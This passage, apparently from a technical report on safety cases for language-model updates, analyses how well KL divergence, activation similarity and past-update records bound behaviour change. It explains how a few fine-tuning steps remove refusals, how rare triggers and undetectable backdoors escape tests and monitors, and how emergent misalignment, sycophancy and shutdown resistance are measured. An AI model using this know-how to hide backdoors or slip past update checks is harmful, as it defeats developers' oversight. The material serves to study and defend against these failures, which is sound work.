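The bound also depends on how the deployed system chooses tokens. Suppose the previous model gave two possible first tokens of a reply probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the updated model reverses them. The divergence is only 0.0008 nats. But if the service always picks the most probable token, the updated system's reply will start differently every time. A divergence computed from the raw probabilities doesn't limit that system's behaviour, so the developer has to compare the two models under the sampling settings that users will get.

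### Refusals and the first few tokens

A per-token average is especially misleading for refusals, because the first few tokens often determine whether a model refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

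The base versions of these models had received no safety training. Starting each of their replies with the words "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Once a reply has started as a refusal, even a model without safety training usually continues it as one.

Qi and colleagues also found that the divergence between the safety-trained and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They measured it on harmful answers written by a third model. The per-token values show where the two models differ, but they don't add up to the divergence over a whole reply, because the chain rule requires replies sampled from the safety-trained model.

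A second experiment, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, did use the updated model's own replies. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the divergence from the starting model was again markedly larger at the early tokens.

A short calculation shows what this does to an average. Suppose the previous model starts with a refusal on 99% of harmful requests, and the updated model on 50%. Suppose also that both models continue in the same way once the reply has started. The divergence at the first token is

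$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}.$$

Over a 500-token reply, that is 0.003 nats per token. Even a reversal from 99% refusals to 1% gives a KL divergence of only about 4.5 nats, or 0.009 per token. Both updates would pass a limit of 0.02 nats per token. An update that slightly changes the wording throughout the reply could exceed that limit without changing any refusals.

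Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical explanation of why the differences gather at the start, for models trained to reduce expected harm while staying close to a base model. Young proves that the training signal at a token equals the covariance between the gradient of the token's log-probability and the harm expected from the finished reply, given the text so far. If the first k tokens already determine whether the reply is harmful, later tokens do not change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero and training does not push those tokens away from the base model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

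Young's result depends on the early tokens determining the outcome, and some training methods change that. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it commits to an answer. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model on safety prompts stays high throughout the reply. A developer therefore can't assume that checking the first five tokens is enough. Plotting the divergence at each position on the relevant prompts would show where the model makes its decision.

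*SAVeR²* also reports that divergence stayed very low on general prompts but was high on safety prompts. The training was meant to do this, but an update that weakens safety could produce the same pattern, so low divergence on general prompts is not evidence about safety prompts.

### Rare inputs in the average

Like an average rate, an average divergence can hide the effect of a trigger. Suppose one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, and the updated model's replies to such inputs diverge from the previous model's by 10 nats. These inputs add only 10/100,000 = 0.0001 nats to the average. Yet on each of them, the updated model could now always show a behaviour that the previous model showed once in 22,000 replies.

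The average divergence therefore puts almost no limit on triggered behaviour. If the developer measures 0.02 nats overall, the divergence on triggered inputs could still be as high as 2,000 nats.

The average is also hard to measure well. A sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 97% chance of not containing the trigger. If one prompt did contain it, that prompt would raise the measured average by only 0.003 nats, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss it. Reporting the largest divergences individually would help detect triggers that happen to be in the sample.

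Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the safety margin for certified regions, doesn't directly apply here because it needs a quantity with an upper limit, and KL divergence has none. Some unseen input could always contribute a very large value, so a confident claim about the true average needs an extra argument that such values are rare or bounded.

### A limit on the worst-case ratio

Another measure limits rare events much better. The maximum divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probability that the updated model gives to a reply and the probability that the previous model gives to it. If this ratio is never more than γ, then adding up the probabilities of all replies that show b gives

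$$p \le \gamma q.$$

If an update makes no reply more than γ times as likely, a one-in-a-million failure can rise to at most γ in a million. A maximum divergence of 0.02 nats means γ ≈ 1.02, so the failure rate could grow by only 2%, whereas a KL divergence of the same size allows it to grow 2,900-fold. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over replies, so it can stay small even when the ratio is enormous on rare replies.

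A limit on the probability ratio between the new and previous models is hard to enforce over a whole reply, because the ratios at each token multiply. A cap of 1.02 per token allows a ratio of about 20,000 over 500 tokens. Keeping the ratio for the whole reply below 10 would require a cap of about 1.0046 per token.

Alternatively, a developer could enforce the limit during generation. The previous model would run beside the updated one, and the system would track how much of the allowed factor the reply had used. Whenever a token's probability would exceed what the remaining factor allows, the system would lower it and give the excess to tokens still below their limits. This roughly doubles the computation per reply and requires the developer to keep the previous model in service.

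The cap also limits what the update can teach. If the previous model gave a correct tax answer 1% of the time, a cap of 10 stops the updated model from giving it more than 10% of the time. The developer would have to lift the cap inside the training domain, which would require a reliable way to decide which requests belong there. Any request wrongly placed inside the domain would lose the cap's protection.

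Measuring the maximum after training is harder still. For a single next token, the developer can compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but there are too many possible replies to check them all. A search can find a reply that breaks a claimed limit, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the limit holds.

A weaker version is within reach. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) proves that, for any γ,

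$$p \le \gamma q + E_\gamma,$$

where E_γ adds up, over all replies, the amount by which the updated model's probability exceeds γ times the previous model's. This can't be more than the probability that the updated model writes a reply whose ratio is above γ, and a developer can estimate that by sampling. Suppose the updated model writes 3,000 independent replies to inputs from Q, and none has a ratio above 10. By the rule of three, E₁₀ is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The rate of any behaviour on those inputs is then at most ten times its old rate plus 0.1 percentage points.

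This holds even for behaviours that nobody listed, unlike the results of an ordinary test suite. But the 0.1 points are far larger than the rate of a one-in-a-million failure, and reducing them enough would take millions of sampled replies. The update must also change the model's outputs very little. If a reply of 500 tokens typically drifts by 0.02 nats per token, its ratio is around 22,000, and almost every sampled reply would break the limit of 10.

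### The KL penalty during training

Developers also use KL divergence as a training penalty, adding a term to the training objective that grows as the model moves away from its previous version. This is a way to produce an update, and the size of the penalty does not measure how far the finished model has moved.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether such a penalty prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The penalty was λ times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same training data. They asked the fine-tuned models the eight open questions used in earlier work, each in three formats, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. The table gives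 the share of misaligned answers at λ = 0.1.

| Training data | 7B, no penalty | 7B, penalty | 32B, no penalty | 32B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 4.18% | 0.00% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 2.21% | 40.83% | 5.83% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 1.58% | 35.42% | 2.50% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 2.04% | 40.83% | 2.92% |

The penalty removed more than 85% of the broad misalignment in every case and made the answers more coherent. On the smaller model, a penalty on the distance between internal features had almost no effect.

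The models also learned less of what the data taught. Kaczér and colleagues measured this by asking questions from the same domain as the training data, where a high rate of bad answers means that the model learned the narrow task. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they varied the strength of the penalty:

| λ | Medical: general questions | Medical: same domain | Code: general questions | Code: same domain |
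|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.04% | 7.46% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% | 0.04% | 5.68% |

A local update would have a high rate in the same domain and a rate near zero on general questions. On code, λ = 0.03 came close to this. On medical advice, no setting came close, because the broad misalignment disappeared only when the model also learned little of the task. This fits Drake and Eberstadt's suggestion that bad medical advice is closer to general misalignment than insecure code is, but each figure comes from a single run.

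The KL penalty was also tested on harmless tasks. One synthetic arithmetic task swapped the meanings of the operators, so that + might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% exact answers on the three swapped versions, but with the penalty the model scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt performance when the operators kept their usual meanings, or on a Faroese question-answering task, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

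In a reinforcement learning experiment on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with λ = 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with λ = 1. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would hinder real customers' tasks. The arithmetic result suggests that the risk is greatest where the new task contradicts something the old model did confidently.

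One weakness of using the penalty to argue for locality is that it was computed on the training data. That data comes from the domain where the developer wants behaviour to change, so a small divergence there doesn't bound the divergence elsewhere. The penalty's success on unrelated questions is an experimental result about certain models and datasets, and Pinsker's inequality doesn't explain it.

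Other methods in the same study show that a penalty isn't necessary either. Mixing in 5% carefully chosen harmless examples reduced emergent misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by 94.3% on average, and the model still learned the narrow task almost fully.

The protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that misalignment spreads again after a small amount of further training without the penalty. A developer who trained one update with the penalty therefore can't rely on it to protect the next.

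In 2025, another team compared seven methods for keeping an update's effects narrow, including a KL penalty on different data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and computed the penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. For the same amount of learning on the medical task, the penalty kept the model better aligned on general questions than mixing those examples into the training data did. It also did better than more elaborate methods. All seven methods still involved a tradeoff between learning and alignment.

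Their second experiment shows how far such protection reaches. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user sometimes proposed an answer, and the answer was always right. The model became better at mathematics, but also more inclined to agree with wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The examples used to counter this worked best on topics close to their own, and only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on those problems. The results for this model varied widely between runs, but they give a developer reason to doubt that keeping a model close to its predecessor on one set of prompts will keep it close on others.

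### Which claims a measured divergence supports

A safety case should therefore cite the divergence that the developer measured after training, whatever penalty the training used. To make this figure relevant to locality, the developer samples whole replies from the updated model, under deployment settings, on fresh inputs outside the training domain. For each reply, the developer subtracts the previous model's log-probability from the updated model's, and the average difference estimates d. Each kind of input needs its own figure, because averaging weapons requests with general chat could hide a change on the weapons requests.

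A small measured KL divergence to the previous model is sound evidence that common behaviours have changed little on average, for the kinds of input tested. This covers style, honesty, refusals and traits the developer did not list. It would have covered sycophancy in GPT-4o, had the divergence been small enough to rule out a noticeable change. Under Pinsker's bound, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats per reply to guarantee that no rate moves by more than one percentage point, and at most 0.000002 nats for a limit of 0.1 points. For a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, the two-outcome bound allows a larger divergence, and 0.0004 nats is enough to keep the rate below 0.2%.

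The same figure can't show that a one-in-a-million failure has stayed rare unless the divergence is millions of times smaller than a nat. It also doesn't cover prompts that contain an unknown trigger or that an attacker has searched for, because it is averaged over other inputs. In these cases the developer would need a bound on the worst-case ratio that holds for every input in the class, or another kind of evidence.

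A large divergence doesn't show that an update is unsafe. If an update makes every reply shorter, the previous model will assign the new replies low probability, and the divergence may reach tens of nats even if no refusal or factual claim has changed. The old test results may still be accurate, but the developer can't use the divergence to show it.

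## Unchanged internal representations as a ground

KL divergence compares the outputs of two model versions. A developer can also compare the activations that lead to those outputs. To do so, the developer runs both versions on the same held-out inputs, which the update's training did not use, and records the activations at one or more layers. The argument for locality then has three premises:

1. On the held-out inputs, the updated model's activations match the previous model's, according to some measure.
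2. The measure would reveal any change that matters for behaviour.
3. The held-out inputs stand for the inputs that the model will meet in use.

If all three hold, the update has not changed behaviour outside its training domain. The comparison takes only one pass through each model per text, and nobody has to judge any replies. Like a KL bound, it doesn't need a list of behaviours.

If the activations at some layer are identical at every token of a text, and the update did not change any later layer, the original and updated models must give the same next-token probabilities on that text. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the later layers too, and the activations match only approximately. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, and so on the choice of measure.

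### Four ways to measure a match

Let h be the previous model's activation vector for an input at some layer, and h′ the updated model's vector for the same input and layer. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{h\cdot h'}{|h|\,|h'|},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The squared distance, |h′ − h|², is zero only when they are identical.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models on a whole set of inputs. In the common linear version, the developer puts the previous model's activations for n inputs into the rows of a matrix H and subtracts each column's average. The table K = HHᵀ then records how similar each pair of inputs looks inside the model. The developer computes K′ from the updated model in the same way, and

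$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|},$$

where the numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator uses their Frobenius norms. The score is 1 when both models arrange the inputs in the same pattern. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) gives the general definition. *The Confidence Score* (2026) explains that the subtraction of averages corrects a weakness of the earlier, uncentred measure, which was sensitive to the average.

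A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations h. It computes w·h + c for a learned vector w and number c, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. A developer can train a probe on the previous model's activations and check whether it gives the same answers on the updated model's.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the score perfect |
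|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Two vectors for one input | Any change in length |
| Squared distance | Two vectors for one input | None |
| Linear CKA | The pattern of similarities across many inputs | The same shift on every input, a rotation, or a uniform change of scale |
| Linear probe | One direction in activation space | Any shift orthogonal to w |

The entry for CKA matters most for emergent misalignment. In the simplest persona account, the update adds the same vector αv to the activations for every input. CKA subtracts the average activations, which removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1 however large α is.

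Probes have the opposite weakness, since they can find only what the developer chose to look for. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* notes that a probe needs concepts and labels chosen in advance. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

### A 5% shift in one direction

Suppose an activation has a norm of 100, and the update adds an orthogonal vector of norm 5. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 100/√(100² + 5²), or 0.9988. The squared distance between them is 25, which is 0.25% of the original activation's squared norm. By either measure, the two activations would appear to match.

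Now suppose the added vector points along the persona direction for malice. A vector of length 100 typically has a component of about 100/64 ≈ 1.6 along a randomly chosen direction. If the malice component varies by about that much between ordinary prompts, a shift of 5 raises it by 3.2 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, this would move a prompt with an average malice component above about 99.9% of ordinary prompts' values before the update. A vector of the same length in a random direction would typically have moved the malice component by only about 5/64 ≈ 0.08, or a twentieth of a standard deviation. The cosine similarity and squared distance are the same in both cases.

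A few very large entries can also dominate the score. Suppose one entry of an activation is 100 and the other 4,095 together have a length of 10. Reversing the sign of all 4,095 still leaves the cosine similarity at 0.98. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* found a similar problem with linear CKA when it compared three models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Linear CKA was lowest at the last layer in all three, but a few large entries accounted for most of that difference. After every entry was rescaled to a common spread, the lowest score in Llama-3.1-8B was at layer 13 of 32 instead of the last.

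A developer can avoid some of these problems by measuring how far the model's representations shift along particular directions, relative to how much they normally vary along those directions between prompts. This works for directions someone has already identified, such as persona directions, but it can't cover every direction that might matter.

### Shifts on unrelated prompts

Studies of narrow fine-tuning have found that activations change on unrelated inputs. Zhang and colleagues could largely reconstruct the shifts on unrelated prompts from the shifts on training prompts. They measured activations on the prompts alone, so the change was present before the model began its reply. They also added the average shift on training prompts to the original model's activations on unrelated prompts. At the middle layer, this brought the activations closer to those of the fine-tuned model, though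 there were exceptions at the last layer.

The original model's activations on a prompt helped predict how harmless the updated model's answer would be. In a regression, they explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between prompts.

These results suggest a better check than an overall score. A developer could find the main directions in which activations on the training prompts moved, then measure how far activations on held-out prompts moved along the same directions. But the study can't provide a threshold for this check. Its reconstruction scores are cosines, which measure the direction of a shift but not its size. The three updates whose activations the team compared were also all trained on harmful data, so the results don't show how much overlap a harmless update would produce.

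### Readable traces of the training topic

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for activation changes on text unrelated to the training. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The training data included false facts, bad medical advice, and number sequences that led one model to express a preference for cats.

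One study ran each updated model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Each average difference was then inserted into a prompt designed to make the model output the words it represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". Across the models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative position were related to the training topic. Adding the difference to a model's activations while it answered everyday requests also produced text like the training data. For example, a request for a joke led to advice on high-growth stocks.

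The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do, without access to the training data. With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results identified it for 39%. Without any test prompts, the activation results revealed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

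Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The training examples all share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that topic everywhere. In a test on three models, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along the trace with the original model's value. All three did worse on their training data, and two did better on web text.

The traces largely disappeared when the team mixed unrelated web text into the training data. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent could on average identify more than the general topic. The models still learned the false facts, although one of the three learned them noticeably less well. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, training on harmful examples diluted with ordinary data also produced misalignment that appeared only with a cue.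 Traces may therefore be weakest in the updates where a developer most needs a warning.

Chat tuning changes how a model responds to almost any request. It also changed the model's activations, but the average difference contained little or no readable trace of the tuning. A developer who took an unreadable difference as a sign of local effects would therefore approve some of the broadest updates.

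CKA would miss all of these traces if the developer computed it separately at each token position. Minder and colleagues interpreted the difference between the two models' average activations, and CKA's centring step removes that difference by subtracting each model's average. The averaging method could itself miss a large shift on a few inputs, since such a shift hardly changes an average over 10,000.

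### A penalty on the distance between activations

If small changes in activations kept an update's effects local, penalizing activation changes during training should reduce emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues tested such a penalty, called LDIFS, alongside the KL penalty from the previous section. LDIFS adds to the training loss a multiple of the squared distance between the original and updated models' activations, measured at every fifth layer and every token of the training data.

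Another method in the same study, preventive steering, targets a single direction. The researchers used Chen and colleagues' method to obtain a persona direction for evil. They added this "evil vector" to the activations during training, which made the update less likely to move the weights in that direction. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from one run.

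| Training data | No defence | Distance penalty | Preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| Legal advice | 25.29% | 26.75% | 1.00% |
| Medical advice | 19.75% | 20.21% | 0.17% |
| Security advice | 26.25% | 24.42% | 1.75% |

The distance penalty barely changed the misalignment, while steering along one direction removed most of it. This fits the arithmetic above, in which total distance is a poor measure of movement along the persona direction. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the two methods differ in more than the number of directions they cover. The penalty also left the narrow learning intact, as the model gave bad answers to medical questions 51.27% of the time with it and 51.73% without it. At that strength the penalty probably restrained the model very little, so the experiment can't show what would have happened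 if the activations had hardly moved.

Steering also interfered with learning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, ordinary training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 90.7%, but accuracy stayed at 66.0% with a weak evil vector and fell to 38.3% with a stronger one.

### Comparing two versions feature by feature

An average difference can show that something changed without separating one change from another. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, can help if the developer trains it on activations from both versions. Each feature then has the same meaning in both models, and the developer can list the features that became stronger or weaker.

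A crosscoder is a related tool built for such comparisons. For each input, it computes one list of feature strengths fⱼ and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations:

$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad h' \approx \sum_j f_j\, d'_j.$$

If dⱼ is close to zero and d′ⱼ is not, feature j exists only in the updated model. Minder and colleagues report applying crosscoders to chat tuning in earlier work, after finding and correcting methodological problems. Both tools only approximate the activations, so they can also miss changes in the part that the features fail to reconstruct.

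*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* proposes that developers record such comparisons in a "transition report". The paper contains two medical examples that are easy to confuse. One, in which a model recommends urgent care 85%, then 90%, then 20% of the time, is hypothetical and serves to illustrate the definitions. The worked case, in which the rate falls from 29.0% to 10.8%, is a measurement on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice and tested it on 93 prompts that described urgent situations. The fall is therefore from about 27 prompts to 10, with a 95% interval of 8.6 to 29.0 points. They describe the experiments as illustrations of the method, and the report for this case includes these entries:

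| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | Urgent-care recommendations fell from 29.0% to 10.8% |
| Location | Linear CKA was lowest at layer 22 of 24 |
| Features | Some features for acute symptoms weakened, and one for diet and long-term risk strengthened |
| Control | The same training on correct advice gave 36.6%, not significantly different from the original |
| Causal test | Restoring the original activations at layer 22 raised the rate to 22.6% |
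| Possible repair | Subtracting one direction at layer 22 made the advice safer |
| Open question | The point in training at which the change appeared |

The causal test is stronger evidence for the location than a similarity score could be, because restoring the activations at layer 3 instead brought no recovery. Comparing both versions also mattered, because eight of the 20 features that changed most had weakened, and none of those eight was among the 20 strongest features in the updated model alone. The report also lists its supporting files and the laws to which its evidence may be relevant, and warns that it does not establish legal compliance.

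Each step of this analysis starts from a change in behaviour that the researchers had already measured, and CKA helped them find where it happened. The format suits a developer who needs to explain a known change. It could also record a comparison that found no change, but the entry for "change in behaviour" would still have to come from tests of the model's replies.

### Triggers and undetectable backdoors

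If an update changes activations only when a prompt contains a trigger, the original and updated models can match exactly on every other input. If the held-out inputs all lack the trigger, even a perfect measure won't detect the change. The third premise is then false, and adding more inputs of the same kind won't help.

Testing for deliberately planted triggers has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, without the bank being able to tell.

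Their first method works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that treats each input as a message followed by a signature and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even given the altered classifier's full description. Testing outputs alone would therefore not reveal the change, however large the test suite. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the method does not hide the added component in the weights, so someone who inspected the network might notice it. Comparing the network's activations with the original's could also show the component running on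 ordinary inputs.

The second method hides the backdoor in the weights, but the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and manipulates only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and training data. For networks with cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve. For ReLU networks, it relies on a different hardness assumption.

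Neither proof applies directly to a fine-tuned language model. Both assume a malicious trainer, and the second concerns someone who receives a single network, whereas a developer who has the previous model can compare it with the new one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. But they show that backdoors of the first kind can, since anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent no longer changes its weights.

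The theorems matter most when a contractor or customer supplies the updated weights. A developer who trains the model in-house is more likely to face accidental triggers, such as the fishing questions that set off the model trained on poisoned recipes. Cryptography doesn't hide these triggers, and they tend to resemble the training data, so a developer can look for them by adding to the held-out set prompts that copy that data's format, topics and system prompts.

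### Using a change as an alarm

Measuring changes in activations can reveal a problem long before testing finds a bad reply. Suppose a developer measures the shift along a persona direction on 1,000 prompts, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The average has a standard error of about 0.03, so an average rise of 0.1 would be detectable. A rise that small might change only a handful of replies in a million, far too few to appear in a test suite of a few thousand.

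Every update changes some activations, though, so the developer has to know how much harmless updates change them. In the medical case, a linear probe at one layer could tell the two versions' replies apart with more than 90% accuracy, but this shows only that the replies differed, as they would after many harmless updates. In a test that included a control update, the researchers added the phrase "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts, and the original Llama-3.1-8B recommended urgent care significantly more often. The version trained on bad medical advice showed no significant increase, but neither did the control, which was trained on creative writing. Without the control, the researchers would have blamed the medical data for an effect that may be common to fine-tuning.

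The developer learns less from unchanged activations than from changed ones. For the same inputs, the KL divergence usually gives a stronger guarantee for little extra work, because the last layer's activations determine the next-token probabilities. If the texts include replies sampled from the updated model, the previous section's bounds on behaviour also apply, whereas no similarity score between activations comes with such a bound.

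If a comparison of activations raises no alarm, how much that should reassure a developer about other inputs depends on how often the comparison detects the kind of shift in question. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates cause a broad shift, and that the comparison raises an alarm for 90% of those and 30% of the rest. After an alarm, the probability of a broad shift rises to about 14%, which justifies more testing. Without one, it falls to about 0.7%. But if the shift appears only with a cue that the held-out inputs lack, the comparison may raise an alarm no more often than it does for updates without a broad shift. In that case, the probability stays at 5% even if the activations match closely.

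## Past results on similar updates as a ground

The example at the end of the previous section assumed that 5% of updates cause a broad shift. A developer can estimate that figure from a record of earlier updates. If earlier updates of this kind stayed local, that is also evidence that this one probably will too. Statisticians call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. In this argument, feature F is resemblance to the updates in the reference class, and the second premise is a count of how many of them stayed local.

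In the same way, insurers can't tell whether a particular driver will crash, but they know how often drivers of the same age and record do. The approach needs no theory of how language models generalise, and it covers any behaviour that the developer tested after each earlier update. Its conclusion is always a probability, and how low that probability can be depends on how many precedents there are and how closely they resemble the new update.

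### Thirty clean precedents

By the rule of three, 30 updates that all stayed local still allow a broad-shift rate of up to about 10%. The exact bounds are:

| Earlier updates, all local | 95% upper bound on the rate of broad shifts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. At that pace a developer would need six years to collect 30 precedents, and by then the model and the training methods would have changed.

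The 10% upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. For a best guess, statisticians often add one imagined case of each outcome to the record, which here gives 1 broad shift in 32 updates, or about 3%. A developer can reasonably use the 3% when deciding where to spend a testing budget, but has to use the upper bound in a safety case made at 95% confidence.

Both figures assume that the 30 precedents really were local, but the developer knows only that the tests found no broad shifts. If the tests catch half of all broad shifts, the upper bound roughly doubles, to 19%. If they catch almost none of a certain kind, the record is almost no evidence about that kind. For example, the models studied by Dubiński and colleagues showed their misalignment when a cue was present. A developer who asked 30 such models only plain questions, without the cue, would wrongly count all 30 updates as local.

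The record also has to include updates that the developer abandoned. Suppose 30 released updates stayed local, but the developer dropped five others because they behaved strangely in testing. If the new update has not yet gone through that testing, it should be compared with all 35, and the observed rate of broad shifts is 14%. This is the usual situation, because the argument is meant to justify skipping some of the tests. Precedents also count for less when they share a cause. Ten updates that reuse the same instruction dataset are closer to one precedent than to ten.

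### What makes two updates alike

Two updates can resemble each other in their training data, method, rank, starting model and dose (the share of the data that could cause trouble). Drake and Eberstadt's results show that method and rank can change the outcome even when the data and model stay the same.

There is a large experiment on the other features. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 language models on selections from 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown. Ten of the datasets each contained 1,000 answers that showed one failure in one field, for example business advice that flatters the user or medical answers with invented statistics. Six contained verified factual answers. The other 16 came from two collections of real post-training data, and in most of them 10% to 50% of the examples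 were flawed. For each failure mode, they asked every model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning, and recorded how often it chose the one misaligned answer.

They counted an increase as a shift only if it was statistically significant across the 200 questions and exceeded the model's ordinary drift, which they estimated by fine-tuning the same model on the six factual datasets. They set the threshold so that at most about 5% of harmless updates would cross it by chance. A developer could likewise run a handful of deliberately harmless updates to measure how far the rates move when nothing is wrong. A limit such as ε_b needs to take that movement into account.

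Chen and colleagues then broke down the variation in whether a shift occurred. The dataset accounted for 33%, the model for 19% and the failure mode for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, along with measurement noise. A past result on similar data is therefore stronger evidence than one on the same model, but either can mislead, because a dataset that causes no shift in one model may cause one in another.

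When the team raised the share of sycophantic examples in ordinary chat data from 0% to 50%, the share of failure modes that shifted rose only slightly. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment when 5% of the data was insecure code. These findings are a reason not to dismiss a bad result from a past update just because the new dataset contains less of the same material.

Requiring precedents to match the update on more features leaves fewer of them. If only six of the 30 precedents used similar data and the same method, the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 39%. The developer can also, perhaps unintentionally, choose a definition of "similar" that excludes the bad cases. Writing the definition down before looking at the outcomes prevents this.

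### Forecasting a shift from the training data

A developer can fit a forecasting model to many past updates and let it learn which features matter, instead of picking one class by hand. To test how this works for a new model, Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets it had not seen. Of the 426 test cases, each a combination of model, dataset and failure mode, 95 (22%) showed a shift. The benchmark includes many deliberately flawed datasets, so this rate doesn't estimate how often commercial updates go wrong.

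The main score is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a shift than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Chen and colleagues first prompted 17 frontier language models directly, giving each a description of the target model and the failure mode, along with 100 of the training examples. These models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Target models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

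Three frontier models' forecasts scored 0.57 to 0.64 without precedents and 0.72 to 0.76 with a table of how the same dataset had affected weaker models. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and the forecasts got slightly worse beyond about seven models. A developer could get such precedents by fine-tuning one or two small models on a new dataset before training the large one.

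The best forecaster, which scored 0.80, needs no earlier training run on the new dataset. It combines four signals:

| Signal | How the forecaster obtains it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, f | How often this failure mode rose in past updates | +0.96 |
| Breadth, g | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode | +2.40 |
| Coherence, c | How consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
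| Susceptibility, s | How often the model chooses the misaligned answer before training | −0.19 |

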